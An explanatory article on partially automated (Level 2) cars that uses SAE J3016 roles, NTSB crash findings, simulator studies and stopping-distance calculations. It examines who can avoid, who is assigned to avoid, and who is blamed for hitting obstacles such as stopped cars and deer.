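# Who avoids the obstacle in a partially automated car, and why hands on the wheel do not settle it

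## The driving task and the driver's assigned role

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed for long stretches, while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise all work this way. Engineers call this arrangement Level 2, after a scale that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014 and that carmakers, regulators and journalists have since adopted.

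Most new cars in China now have such a system. 唐 (2026), in *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*, a July report for the state news agency Xinhua, cited industry ministry figures showing that 70.5% of new passenger cars so far that year had Level 2 assistance and 34.2% had a navigation-guided version of it. According to IT之家's *工信部：我国搭载组合驾驶辅助乘用车新车市场渗透率达到70%* (2026), the ministry defines the system as one that assists a driver who is continuously observing the traffic and controlling the car.

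American figures are older and count something slightly different. MITRE's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024) uses equipment records for about 98 million vehicles, which carmakers shared in a partnership with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Business Wire reported that adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which together make a Level 2 system, each reached more than half of new vehicles in the data, which end at model year 2023. The share with both could be lower, since some cars may have only one. The cars already on the road change much more slowly, because the average American passenger vehicle is 12.5 years old. The National Safety Council cites an insurance-industry forecast that only 19% of registered US vehicles will have both functions by 2027. All of these figures measure how many vehicles have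 the equipment, not how often drivers switch it on.

### The parts of driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, starts from a list of what driving involves from moment to moment. The list includes steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing a destination or route. SAE International calls the watching and responding together "object and event detection and response" (OEDR), which can be described more plainly as hazard detection and response.

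Three parts of the driving task matter for obstacles: steering, speed control, and hazard detection and response. The boundary between them is not obvious, because a driver avoids an obstacle by steering or braking. The parts differ in the information they need. Steering, as J3016 defines it, includes detecting where the car is between the lane boundaries, but not detecting a ladder lying in the lane. A system can therefore steer correctly by this definition and still hit the ladder.

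J3016 also divides driving by time scale, following the psychologist John Michon. Strategic effort is trip planning, tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, and operational effort consists of split-second reactions. Operational effort includes both the tiny steering corrections that hold a lane and the sudden movement that avoids an obstacle. Level 2 automation takes over the corrections but leaves the sudden movement to the driver.

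### Three functions

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, slows to keep a gap behind a vehicle ahead, and accelerates when the road clears. Ordinary cruise control only holds the speed, and SAE International does not count it as driving automation because it does not react to anything outside the car.

Lane centring continuously adjusts the steering to help the driver keep the car in the middle of its lane, according to Telematics Wire. It is easy to confuse with lane keeping assistance, which J3016 defines as a momentary intervention in a potentially hazardous situation. Even specialists use the names differently. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the SAE scale, treats lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 function that keeps the car centred, while J3016 leaves it off the scale.

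Automatic emergency braking briefly applies the brakes when the car's sensors indicate that a collision is close and the driver has not reacted enough. The driver does not need to switch it on for each journey, and it does nothing in normal driving. It is also far more common than the other two. In the American data, it belongs to a group of features present in 91% to 94% of new vehicles.

### Who does what at each level

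The levels sort features by which parts of driving the system performs and which parts remain for the person.

| Level | Steering and speed control | Hazard detection and response | If the system cannot continue | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Driver, supervising |
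| 2, partial automation | System does both | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Driver, supervising |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person takes over when asked | Stand-in, ready to drive |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System brings the car to a safe stop | Passenger |

Level 5 is Level 4 without limits on where and when the system can operate. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip, such as Level 0 on a village street, Level 2 on the motorway and perhaps Level 3 in a traffic jam.

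The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, though its replacement is in preparation. ISO publishes the same text internationally as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is still in its first edition. The German standards institute DIN's page for the revision, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists a committee draft and dates the start of the work to August 2023.

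At Level 2 the system detects some hazards itself, since it must detect a car to follow it. SAE International calls this ability limited because there are events the feature cannot recognise or respond to, and it gives the driver the job of completing the task by supervising. Supervising means monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate, doing the rest of the driving, and taking back the whole task immediately when necessary. The driver is not supposed to wait for an alert. In one J3016 example, adaptive cruise control fails to keep the gap to the car ahead in a curve, and the driver notices and brakes.

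A car that does not slow for the ladder is not necessarily malfunctioning either, and may be working as its makers specified. J3016 reserves the term "system failure" for faults that stop a system from reliably doing its share of the driving. It excludes brief lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature.

The standard gives drivers some latitude in how they supervise, noting that people in ordinary cars can drive competently while glancing away to read a sign or tune a radio. Its list of the driver's duties at Level 2 does not mention hands. Some newer systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Kim and colleagues point out that these are still Level 2, although some manufacturers advertise them as "L2+". SAE International rejects such in-between labels because they make it unclear who is doing what.

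At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, including detecting and responding to hazards. It therefore has to deal with the ladder. Under J3016, responding to urgent, safety-critical events is part of a Level 3 system's normal operation. The person no longer has to supervise but must be receptive. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. The person must notice a take-over request (a "request to intervene" in J3016) or an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, which may occur without a request.

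The two levels also differ in how the system returns control to the driver. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature, which can no longer detect the lane markings reliably and switches off as it displays a message. The driver has to steer at once. When a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 system, the system issues a take-over request and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds while the person gets ready. J3016 requires "at least several seconds" and sufficient time for an appropriate response, but it does not specify how much time a given person needs.

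NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart for the public, uses the same caption for Levels 0, 1 and 2, "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. Very few people have been in a Level 3 car. In China, the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models only in December 2025, for designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, according to *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, a discussion among lawyers in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报).

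### A role can outlast the person's attention

A level describes what the driver and the system are each meant by design to do, not what they are actually doing. Under J3016, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". Likewise, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep and would not hear a take-over request is still the one who is supposed to take over.

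The manufacturer determines the roles through the system's design and the instructions to its user. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level reflects the manufacturer's intention. This is useful because if a driver's inattention could change a Level 2 car's level, nobody could say in advance which tasks belonged to the driver and which to the system. But a carmaker can assign the driver the task of catching every hazard the system misses, including those no driver could catch in time, and the feature will still be Level 2. J3016 sets no performance requirements, and SAE International describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative".

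Automatic emergency braking may do more than any other function to prevent collisions, yet a car with no other assistance is Level 0 however good its emergency braking is. J3016 defines driving automation as "sustained", meaning that it does part or all of the driving continuously, both when something happens on the road and when nothing does. Emergency braking acts only for a moment, as anti-lock brakes and stability control do, so the driver's role is the same before, during and after. A Level 2 car may also have emergency braking alongside its automation, but the driver is still responsible for responding to hazards. Braking in an emergency becomes part of the automated system's own task only from Level 3 upwards.

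Kim and colleagues object that a single number from 0 to 5 merges what a system can do with what the person must do. They would describe the two separately. Their evidence on how people use the scale is thin, mainly one workshop with seven European experts, but their objection is conceptual and does not depend on the sample. They also cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues, which found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car when not even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. People who believe that are unlikely to know clearly which hazards they must handle themselves.

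### Three questions about one obstacle

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling along a motorway when the ladder comes into view. Whether the driver, the car, both or neither can avoid it depends on how far ahead the ladder becomes visible, how fast the car is going, whether the cameras or radar detect it, and how long the driver needs to start braking or steering.

Under J3016, the system's design determines who is assigned to avoid the ladder, regardless of how far away it is. At Level 2, that is the driver, even when the ladder is too close for any human to react in time.

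Courts, insurers, regulators and the public decide who answers for the crash, not the levels of automation. SAE International calls the levels "technical rather than legal" and warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. A legal system can hold the driver responsible because the design gave the driver the task, or it can consider what the driver could have done, or what the manufacturer sold and how it advertised it. Some of the rules for Level 3 are still being drafted. In China, for example, a bill with a special chapter on automated cars had its first reading in August 2026.

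People often confuse who can avoid an obstacle, who is assigned to avoid it, and who will be blamed for hitting it, because the answer is often the same. An alert driver on an otherwise clear road can avoid a ladder in the lane, has the job of avoiding it, and will probably be blamed for hitting it. The answers differ when emergency braking saves a driver who was looking at a phone, since the car was able to avoid an obstacle that the driver was assigned to avoid. A more troubling difference arises when the design assigns an obstacle to a driver who cannot avoid it. How often that happens depends partly on whether the driver was just steering and braking directly, steering and braking while the car strengthened or corrected those movements, or only setting a speed and a following gap for the car to hold.

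## Direct, augmented and parametric control

In direct control, the driver sets the car's path and speed from moment to moment with the wheel and pedals. In augmented control, the driver still steers and brakes, but the car strengthens, corrects or briefly overrides those inputs. In parametric control, the driver sets values such as a speed, a following gap and a lane, and the car continuously steers and brakes to hold them.

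These names describe how a driver's decisions reach the wheels. They are not part of J3016 and correspond only loosely to its levels. A car with only automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, yet its driver has augmented control. A Level 2 system gives the driver parametric control of both steering and speed. Someone using adaptive cruise control alone has parametric control of speed and direct control of steering, so it often helps to consider the two separately.

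### A stopped car in the lane

Suppose a car has broken down in the driver's lane on a motorway.

| | Direct control | Augmented control | Parametric control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What detects the stopped car | The driver's eyes | The driver's eyes and the car's sensors | The car's sensors, and the driver's eyes if the driver is watching |
| Who decides to avoid it | Driver | Driver, or the software if a collision is close | The software, if it treats the stopped car as something to slow for; otherwise the driver |
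| Who acts | Driver | Driver, with braking or steering force from the car | The car, or the driver after taking over |
| If nobody responds | The car hits it | Emergency braking may prevent or soften the crash | The car holds its lane and speed towards the stopped car, unless emergency braking works |

J3016 makes the driver responsible for avoiding the stopped car under all three types of control, provided that the parametric system is at Level 2 or below. The types differ in what the driver has to do to avoid it.

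A driver with direct control already has one foot on the accelerator and both hands making small steering corrections when the stopped car comes into view, so avoiding it means changing something the driver is already doing. The same is true under augmented control, because emergency braking typically engages very late, for example when less than 0.8 seconds remain before impact, and the driver drives normally until then.

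Under parametric control, the driver may properly be doing nothing with the wheel or pedals. To avoid the stopped car, the driver has to see it, notice that their own car is not slowing, and then start to brake or steer. Until braking should begin, a system that is about to brake behaves the same as one that will never brake, so a driver who waits to find out which it is loses time. Braking at the first sight of any obstacle avoids this delay, but it will often interrupt a system that would have coped, and few people will keep doing it for long.

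An inattentive driver using direct control can also hit a stopped car. But parametric control keeps the car centred in its lane and at full speed even when the driver isn't paying attention, as it did in two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in 2024.

### Supervisory control and other vocabularies

Parametric control is close to an older idea that Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who studied how people work with automated machines, called supervisory control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) explains that the human monitors the automation and adjusts it from time to time, while the automation controls the process. A driver who wants the car to behave differently changes a setting, such as the following gap, or takes over.

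"Supervisory" describes the person's role, while "parametric" describes how the person still influences the car. The second term is more useful here because it emphasizes how little a driver can convey through settings. A driver can set adaptive cruise control to a longer gap or a lower speed, but has no setting to indicate that a car ahead has its hazard lights on and isn't moving.

In a 1978 report, Sheridan and William Verplank also distinguished sharing control, when a human and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, when they work on it at different times. This distinction cuts across the three kinds of control. A motor that pushes gently on the steering wheel while the driver steers is an example of sharing. De Winter and colleagues count emergency braking as trading, since the automation briefly takes over braking from the driver. Both count as augmented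 control here because the driver was already driving when the hazard appeared.

The word "direct" has another meaning in policy research. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) studied American government policy on autonomous weapons and automated vehicles and divided human control into direct and indirect. Direct control, in their sense, concerns how far a system depends on a human, including whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance because of its design, testing and review. A driver supervising BlueCruise has direct control in their sense, because the driver can take over at any moment, but parametric control in the sense used here.

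Firlej and Taeihagh's typology suits a regulator deciding whether to require an override or better testing. It is less helpful for working out whether a particular driver could have avoided the stopped car, as one of their own examples shows. They imagine a weapon that engages targets by itself, with an operator who can veto an engagement but has very little time. They ask whether a human really controls such a weapon, and argue that the difficulty is specifying when the operator is actually able to use the override. A driver with a working brake pedal and a stopped car two seconds ahead is in much the same position.

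### Why cruise control may ignore a stopped car

Adaptive cruise control can follow moving traffic well and still drive into a stationary car, sometimes because its makers chose not to have it slow down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes one such choice in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Above 65 mph, the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, even when the sensors have detected them.

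Ford defines a "stationary" vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. This includes a car that broke down before the Ford arrived, but not one that brakes to a halt while the Ford is tracking it. So a driver who has watched the system slow for braking traffic many times has learned very little about what it will do with a broken-down car, although the two look alike from the driver's seat.

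The rule is meant to prevent false braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up bridges, overpasses and signs, which the software can mistake for stationary vehicles. A faster car has to start braking from further away, and Ford told the NTSB that the chance of selecting the wrong target rises at long range. A car that braked hard for an overpass at 70 mph might be hit from behind. Ford considers its approach consistent with the rest of the industry.

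This engineering argument is reasonable. A car passes far more signs and bridges than broken-down vehicles, so even a low rate of mistakes could produce more unnecessary braking than useful braking. But the argument relies on the driver to deal with the stopped cars that the system deliberately ignores, and a driver can do that more reliably if told the rule. The owner's manual warns that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it does not mention that above 65 mph the system will not slow for stationary vehicles it has detected.

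The threshold is also within the range of speeds people drive at when using the system. Ford allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, only on certain motorway-type roads, and a maximum set speed of 113 mph with hands on the wheel. On a road with a 70 mph limit, a driver can obey every instruction and still be going at a speed where the cruise control will not slow for the broken-down car.

Below 65 mph, the cruise control may slow for a stationary vehicle, but only if the software classifies the object as a hazard. It may also fail to slow during a complicated manoeuvre such as a sudden lane change.

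Automatic emergency braking on the Mach-E is supposed to work for vehicles ahead at any speed above 3 mph, with no 65 mph cut-off. However, it brakes only when the radar and camera together give a high level of confidence, again because of the danger of false alarms. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark. Emergency braking is therefore a poor backup for the cruise control in this case, since stationary targets at high speed are difficult for both systems. Drivers can also switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise, although the feature comes back on the next time they start the car.

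Regulators and testers have begun to raise their standards for how cars respond to stationary vehicles. From September 2029, an American rule will require emergency braking in most new passenger vehicles to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to about 90 mph. The rule doesn't cover cruise control. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, began to assess adaptive cruise control in 2024, and its October 2025 protocol includes approaches to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h, or about 81 mph. These tests show that testers think manufacturers can work on the problem, but they don't help people who already own cars with the older design.

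### Choices before the hazard appears

The driver of the Ford can take over and brake if there is enough time. Otherwise, the driver can help avoid the stopped car only through choices made before it was visible.

The most important of these is the set speed. As under direct control, a lower speed leaves more time and makes any crash less severe. In the Ford, it also determines whether the cruise control can slow for an obstacle at all, so the difference between 64 and 66 mph matters much more than a driver would have reason to expect. Ford offers a version of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but drivers can set it up to 20 mph over the limit and can use BlueCruise without it.

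The gap to the vehicle ahead matters most when that vehicle hides the obstacle. Suppose the driver is following two seconds behind a van, and the van swerves out of the lane just before it reaches the broken-down car. The driver then has little more than two seconds to see the car, understand that it is stationary, notice that the Ford is not braking, and act. A longer gap would have allowed more time, but the driver chose the gap perhaps half an hour earlier, when nothing suggested that it would matter.

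Drivers also choose where to switch the system on, although manufacturers can limit that choice. Ford restricts hands-free driving to roads that it has approved and mapped in detail. The version that requires hands on the wheel works on most roads with suitable lane markings. Closed or narrowed lanes usually switch off either version, but roadworks alone do not.

To make a good choice about speed, a driver would need to know about the 65 mph rule, the weaknesses of emergency braking at night, and how the two combine, so picking a high speed does not mean the driver has simply accepted the risk. The NTSB argues that expecting drivers to understand such limitations while they weigh the risks of speeding is not an effective safety strategy. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use and set speed tolerances that account for what the system can do.

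### When the driver presses the accelerator

Drivers can use more than one kind of control at the same time. De Winter and colleagues give the example of someone who uses adaptive cruise control and a steering wheel that applies guiding forces. The driver and the car share the steering but trade control of the speed.

BlueCruise also has mixed states. The driver can make small steering adjustments within the lane while the system stays on, which Ford calls cooperative steering. Pressing the accelerator in hands-free mode gives the driver control of the speed, and if the car then goes above 80 mph, the system stays on but switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

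A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows how misleading the word "engaged" can be in such a state. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver of a Tesla Model 3 told police the self-driving software was on. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name. But data from the car indicated that the driver had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It went straight on at a junction where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing a person inside.

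The driver had switched the system on but was setting the speed with the accelerator, so in the terms used here, control of speed had become direct. The NTSB has not said in its preliminary report whether the software was still steering or why the driver pressed the pedal. Fortune took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. That is plausible for the speed, but investigators have not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. A pressed accelerator was also at issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over an earlier fatal crash in Florida.

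Most overrides are less dramatic. A driver may press the accelerator gently to pass a lorry faster, or because the cruise control has slowed too much for a bend, while the car goes on steering. If there is a stopped car ahead, the driver is at greater risk than they might think from the working steering assistance, because the cruise control cannot slow the car while the driver's foot is overriding it. A driver who thinks of the system as "on" may expect it to slow down anyway.

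### An experiment with invisible obstacles

If it matters whether the driver is already acting, drivers should avoid obstacles differently under different control schemes. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan (*Who's the Boss?*, 2020). Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle along a winding track at a constant 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), which they could not change. Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline. Each obstacle appeared when the vehicle was 40 metres away, which gave the participant about four seconds to avoid it.

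The researchers made two of the ten obstacles invisible to the driver and hid another two from the automation. The participants knew this, but not which obstacles would be affected. They drove three runs under each of three schemes:

- With "autopilot", the automation steered, and the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over.
- With "active safety", the driver steered, and the automation seized the wheel when it predicted a collision.
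- With "haptic shared control", both steered all the time through the same motorised wheel. The driver could feel what the automation was doing, and could overpower it by gripping harder or give way by relaxing.

Autopilot here resembles parametric control of steering, while the other two are forms of augmented control. The participants and the automation also drove separately. Each avoided every obstacle it could detect and hit every one it could not. At least one of the two could always detect the obstacle, so a perfect team would have hit nothing.

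| Scheme | Visible to both | Invisible to the driver | Invisible to the automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that it gave the best overall team performance. The hits alone do not establish that, because the overall difference between the three schemes was not statistically significant (p = 0.398). The schemes differed significantly only for obstacles that the driver could not see, where active safety did much worse than the other two. Participants often would not let go of the wheel when the automation tried to steer round these obstacles. The stronger evidence for haptic shared control is that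 when participants avoided an obstacle, they strayed less from the centreline than with either of the other schemes, and began to move aside earlier than with autopilot.

The obstacles the automation could not detect resemble a broken-down car that cruise control ignores. Participants using autopilot hit only one of 66, considerably fewer than we might expect from the argument about having to start from nothing. But they moved aside later. On average they were a metre off the centreline 8.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 11.0 metres under active safety, where they were already steering. At this speed the difference is about a quarter of a second. They also swung out wider. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the time participants took to realise that the automation had failed and to press the button.

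A delay of a quarter of a second did little harm when people had four seconds to respond and expected the automation to miss one obstacle in five. Motorway speeds are three times as high, and a driver may go for months without meeting a stopped car. The researchers point out that people probably handle a rare failure very differently from one they expect. The experiment supports the claim that starting an action takes longer than adjusting one already under way, but it cannot show how much longer for an ordinary driver after an hour of uneventful cruising.

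When the human and the automation shared control, they hit nine of the 594 obstacles visible to both, although neither hit any of these when driving alone.

### Sharing control or trading it

The poor result for active safety is a problem for parallel autonomy, an ambitious form of augmented control in which the human drives while a capable automated system runs alongside and intervenes only to prevent a crash. It appeals to people who think self-driving technology could save lives long before it can do without a driver. De Winter and colleagues quote Gill Pratt of Toyota saying that the technology that will eventually make self-driving cars safe can go into human-driven ones. But a driver who cannot see the reason for an intervention may resist it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the problem would be very different in a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the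 road wheels, since the car could then swerve without pulling against the driver's hands. Returning control to the driver afterwards might take longer, however.

Braking is less of a problem because the driver has no grip on the brakes to relax. For the broken-down car on the motorway, the more pressing question is whether drivers should hand over continuous control at all while they remain responsible for watching. De Winter and colleagues present the two sides as a debate, which grew out of ten years of arguing the matter in front of students.

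David Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel. The driver can feel what the automation is doing and where it is having difficulty, and can correct it without switching it off. Abbink's laboratory applied the same idea to speed by building an accelerator pedal that uses the same information as adaptive cruise control and pushes back against the driver's foot as the car gets too close to the one ahead. The driver still sets the speed. If the sensors miss a stopped car, the pedal will give no warning, but the driver's foot is already on it and the driver is used to slowing down without a prompt.

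Abbink's best evidence is a 2008 simulator study of steering by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control with the automation recovered easily and stayed on the road, while those who had been trading control with it regained control too late.

Joost de Winter replies that the benefits in normal driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with haptic shared control. In another, shared control made car-following slightly less steady. People may also use the added safety to drive faster. In one study, they averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it, though reducing the guiding forces at high speed prevented this increase. De Winter also doubts that keeping a human in the loop is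 always desirable, since humans can be slow and unreliable. Operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power stations are deliberately kept out of the loop in some critical situations.

These arguments are partly about different things. A centimetre of lane position is a poor measure of a scheme meant mainly to help when the automation fails, as Abbink says. But the examples of trains and power stations apply only if the automation can handle the emergency by itself, and a cruise control that ignores stopped cars cannot. Very few studies have compared sharing control with trading it, so neither position has much direct evidence about rare failures on real roads.

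A real car can also fall between the two. NTSB cites a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura of systems that yield more easily when the driver turns the wheel. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged, apparently because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and it means selling people a system that is noticeably worse at keeping the car centred, which is what they bought it for.

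Abbink accepts that traded control will be the better choice once automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on. Until then, Abbink argues, a driver who is responsible for the automation's failures should share control with it. The three researchers agree in the end that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. A motorway is usually simple, which is why people switch the system on there, but a broken-down car can make it complicated within a few seconds, when it is too late to choose a different design.

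## A deer on the road: when there is too little time to react

A broken-down car stays where it is, and on a straight road a driver may see it from several hundred metres away. A deer can step out of the trees when the car is only two seconds from it. Whether anyone can stop in time depends on how much road the car uses up, which is simple to calculate:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

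The first term is the distance the car covers at its initial speed before the driver or the system starts braking. The second is the distance it needs to stop once the brakes are on. Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

### Sixty metres at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and can brake at 7 m/s². A deer steps out 60 metres ahead. Without braking, the car will reach it in 2.2 seconds. Stopping takes 55 metres, so the car can stop in time only if braking starts within about 0.2 seconds.

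| Who brakes | Response time | Distance covered before braking | Speed at impact | Highest speed that allows a stop within 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.3 s | 8 m | 25 km/h | 97 km/h |
| Driver with direct control | 1.5 s | 42 m | 82 km/h | 73 km/h |
| Supervising driver | 2.5 s | 69 m | 100 km/h | 59 km/h |

These response times are illustrative. The car would travel 69 metres in the 2.5 seconds the supervising driver takes to respond, so it hits the deer before the driver begins to brake.

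The automatic system brakes 1.2 seconds earlier than the driver with direct control, which makes a large difference because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed. With the automatic system, the car reaches the deer at 25 km/h, with about 6% of the energy it had at 100 km/h. With the driver braking, it arrives at 82 km/h and still has about two thirds of that energy. Early braking also gives the deer more time to leave. The automatic system delays the car's arrival by more than a second, while the driver, who brakes after 1.5 seconds, delays it by less than a tenth of a second.

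### Who could have stopped

The same formula gives the distance each of the three needs to stop before hitting the deer. At 100 km/h, there are four cases.

| Where the deer steps out | Time available | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 63 m ahead | Under 2.3 s | Nobody |
| 63 to 97 m | 2.3 to 3.5 s | Only the automatic system |
| 97 to 125 m | 3.5 to 4.5 s | The system, or an attentive driver with direct control, but not a supervising driver |
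| More than 125 m | Over 4.5 s | A supervising driver as well |

Nobody can stop for the deer at 60 metres. At 80 km/h the boundaries fall to 42, 69 and 91 metres, so an automatic system could stop for the same deer. The table leaves out swerving, which may work when there isn't room to stop but can put the car into a tree or an oncoming lorry. Lane-centring systems are also limited in how hard they can steer, which matters most on bends.

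J3016 gives the driver of a Level 2 car the job of responding to the deer in all four cases, but that does not mean the driver is equally to blame in each.

When nobody could have stopped in time, it makes little sense to blame the driver for braking late. It still matters whether 100 km/h was a reasonable speed for that road at that hour. The driver usually chose that speed, perhaps by pressing a button twenty minutes earlier. If the software chose it, as a cruise control that follows the speed limit can, the manufacturer is partly responsible for the choice.

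If an automatic system could have stopped in time but a human could not, the driver is again not at fault for failing to brake. Only the manufacturer could have made the car brake, but that does not always mean it had a duty to do so. A car without emergency braking would also have hit the deer, and a system that brakes whenever it mistakes a bush for a deer is dangerous too. The manufacturer's responsibility depends largely on what a reasonable manufacturer could have built and what this one led buyers to expect.

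The deer between 97 and 125 metres away is the most troubling case for Level 2, because a driver who is watching the road as instructed may still hit an animal they would have avoided when driving normally. The delay comes from an arrangement that the manufacturer designed and the driver chose to use. Blaming only the driver's slow reaction ignores this, although a manufacturer could fairly answer that the same system may prevent other crashes.

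If the deer is more than 125 metres away when it appears, the driver can do the job the design assigns. A driver who hits it while reading messages is at fault in the ordinary sense. A driver who was watching the road is harder to judge, because in test-track experiments some drivers saw an obstacle and hit it anyway.

### How long drivers take

How many deer fall into the troublesome middle range depends on how much slower a supervising driver reacts than a manual driver. Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies put a manual driver's typical response time at about 0.7 seconds when the driver knows exactly when to brake, 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of a car ahead, and 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly enters the road, as a deer does.

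The largest body of evidence on supervising drivers comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a take-over request, or from a critical event on the road, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

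| Experimental condition | Number of average times | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 62 | 2.14 s |
| Level 3 or above | 458 | 2.80 s |
| No take-over request | 34 | 2.40 s |
| Take-over request | 486 | 2.75 s |
| Urgent situation | 295 | 2.25 s |
| Holding a device | 108 | 3.61 s |

With the deer 60 metres ahead, a driver who took the Level 2 mean of 2.14 seconds to touch the brake would do so about half a metre before reaching it.

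When researchers tested drivers with and without a take-over request in the same experiment, the request shortened the response by 0.58 seconds on average. Comparing across experiments is misleading. Drivers who got no request responded faster, but the experiments without one mostly involved Level 2, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road. A driver supervising a Level 2 car is unlikely to get a request when a deer appears, because the system would have to detect the deer first.

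Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates these influences. For an urgent situation at Level 2, with no request, distracting task or other traffic, their coefficients give about 1.8 seconds. If the driver is looking at a handheld phone, they give about 2.5 seconds. The second figure is more speculative because it assumes that effects measured largely at higher levels of automation combine in the same way at Level 2.

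So the average delay from supervising attentively may be closer to 0.3 seconds than to the full second in the example. That roughly agrees with the Michigan simulator experiment, in which drivers using autopilot moved aside about a quarter of a second later than drivers who were already steering. With a response time of 1.8 seconds, a supervising driver at 100 km/h could stop for a deer 106 metres away, and the range of distances at which only a driver with direct control could stop shrinks from 28 metres to 9. The comparison with Green's figure is rough because the experiments used different methods and hazards.

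The averages probably understate the problem on real roads. They exclude participants who never responded. Most of the experiments also tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers responded about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. A driver who meets one deer in three years of using a system does not get that practice.

Averages are also a poor guide to crash risk. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, on how long drivers look away from the road, to argue that collision risk depends on the outliers. Most glances at a navigation screen are short and harmless, but a car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in two seconds. A driver who looks down for that long just as the deer steps out will look up with 4 metres left. The same is true under direct control, and automation makes it worse only if it leads drivers to look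 away for longer or more often.

Drivers respond faster when they have less time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found mean take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds in experiments that gave drivers 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds respectively. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over, so those with long take-over times may have been able to respond faster. In one study, participants asked to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds. Part of the pattern is an artefact, however, because an experiment that allows only three seconds before a collision cannot record a four-second response.

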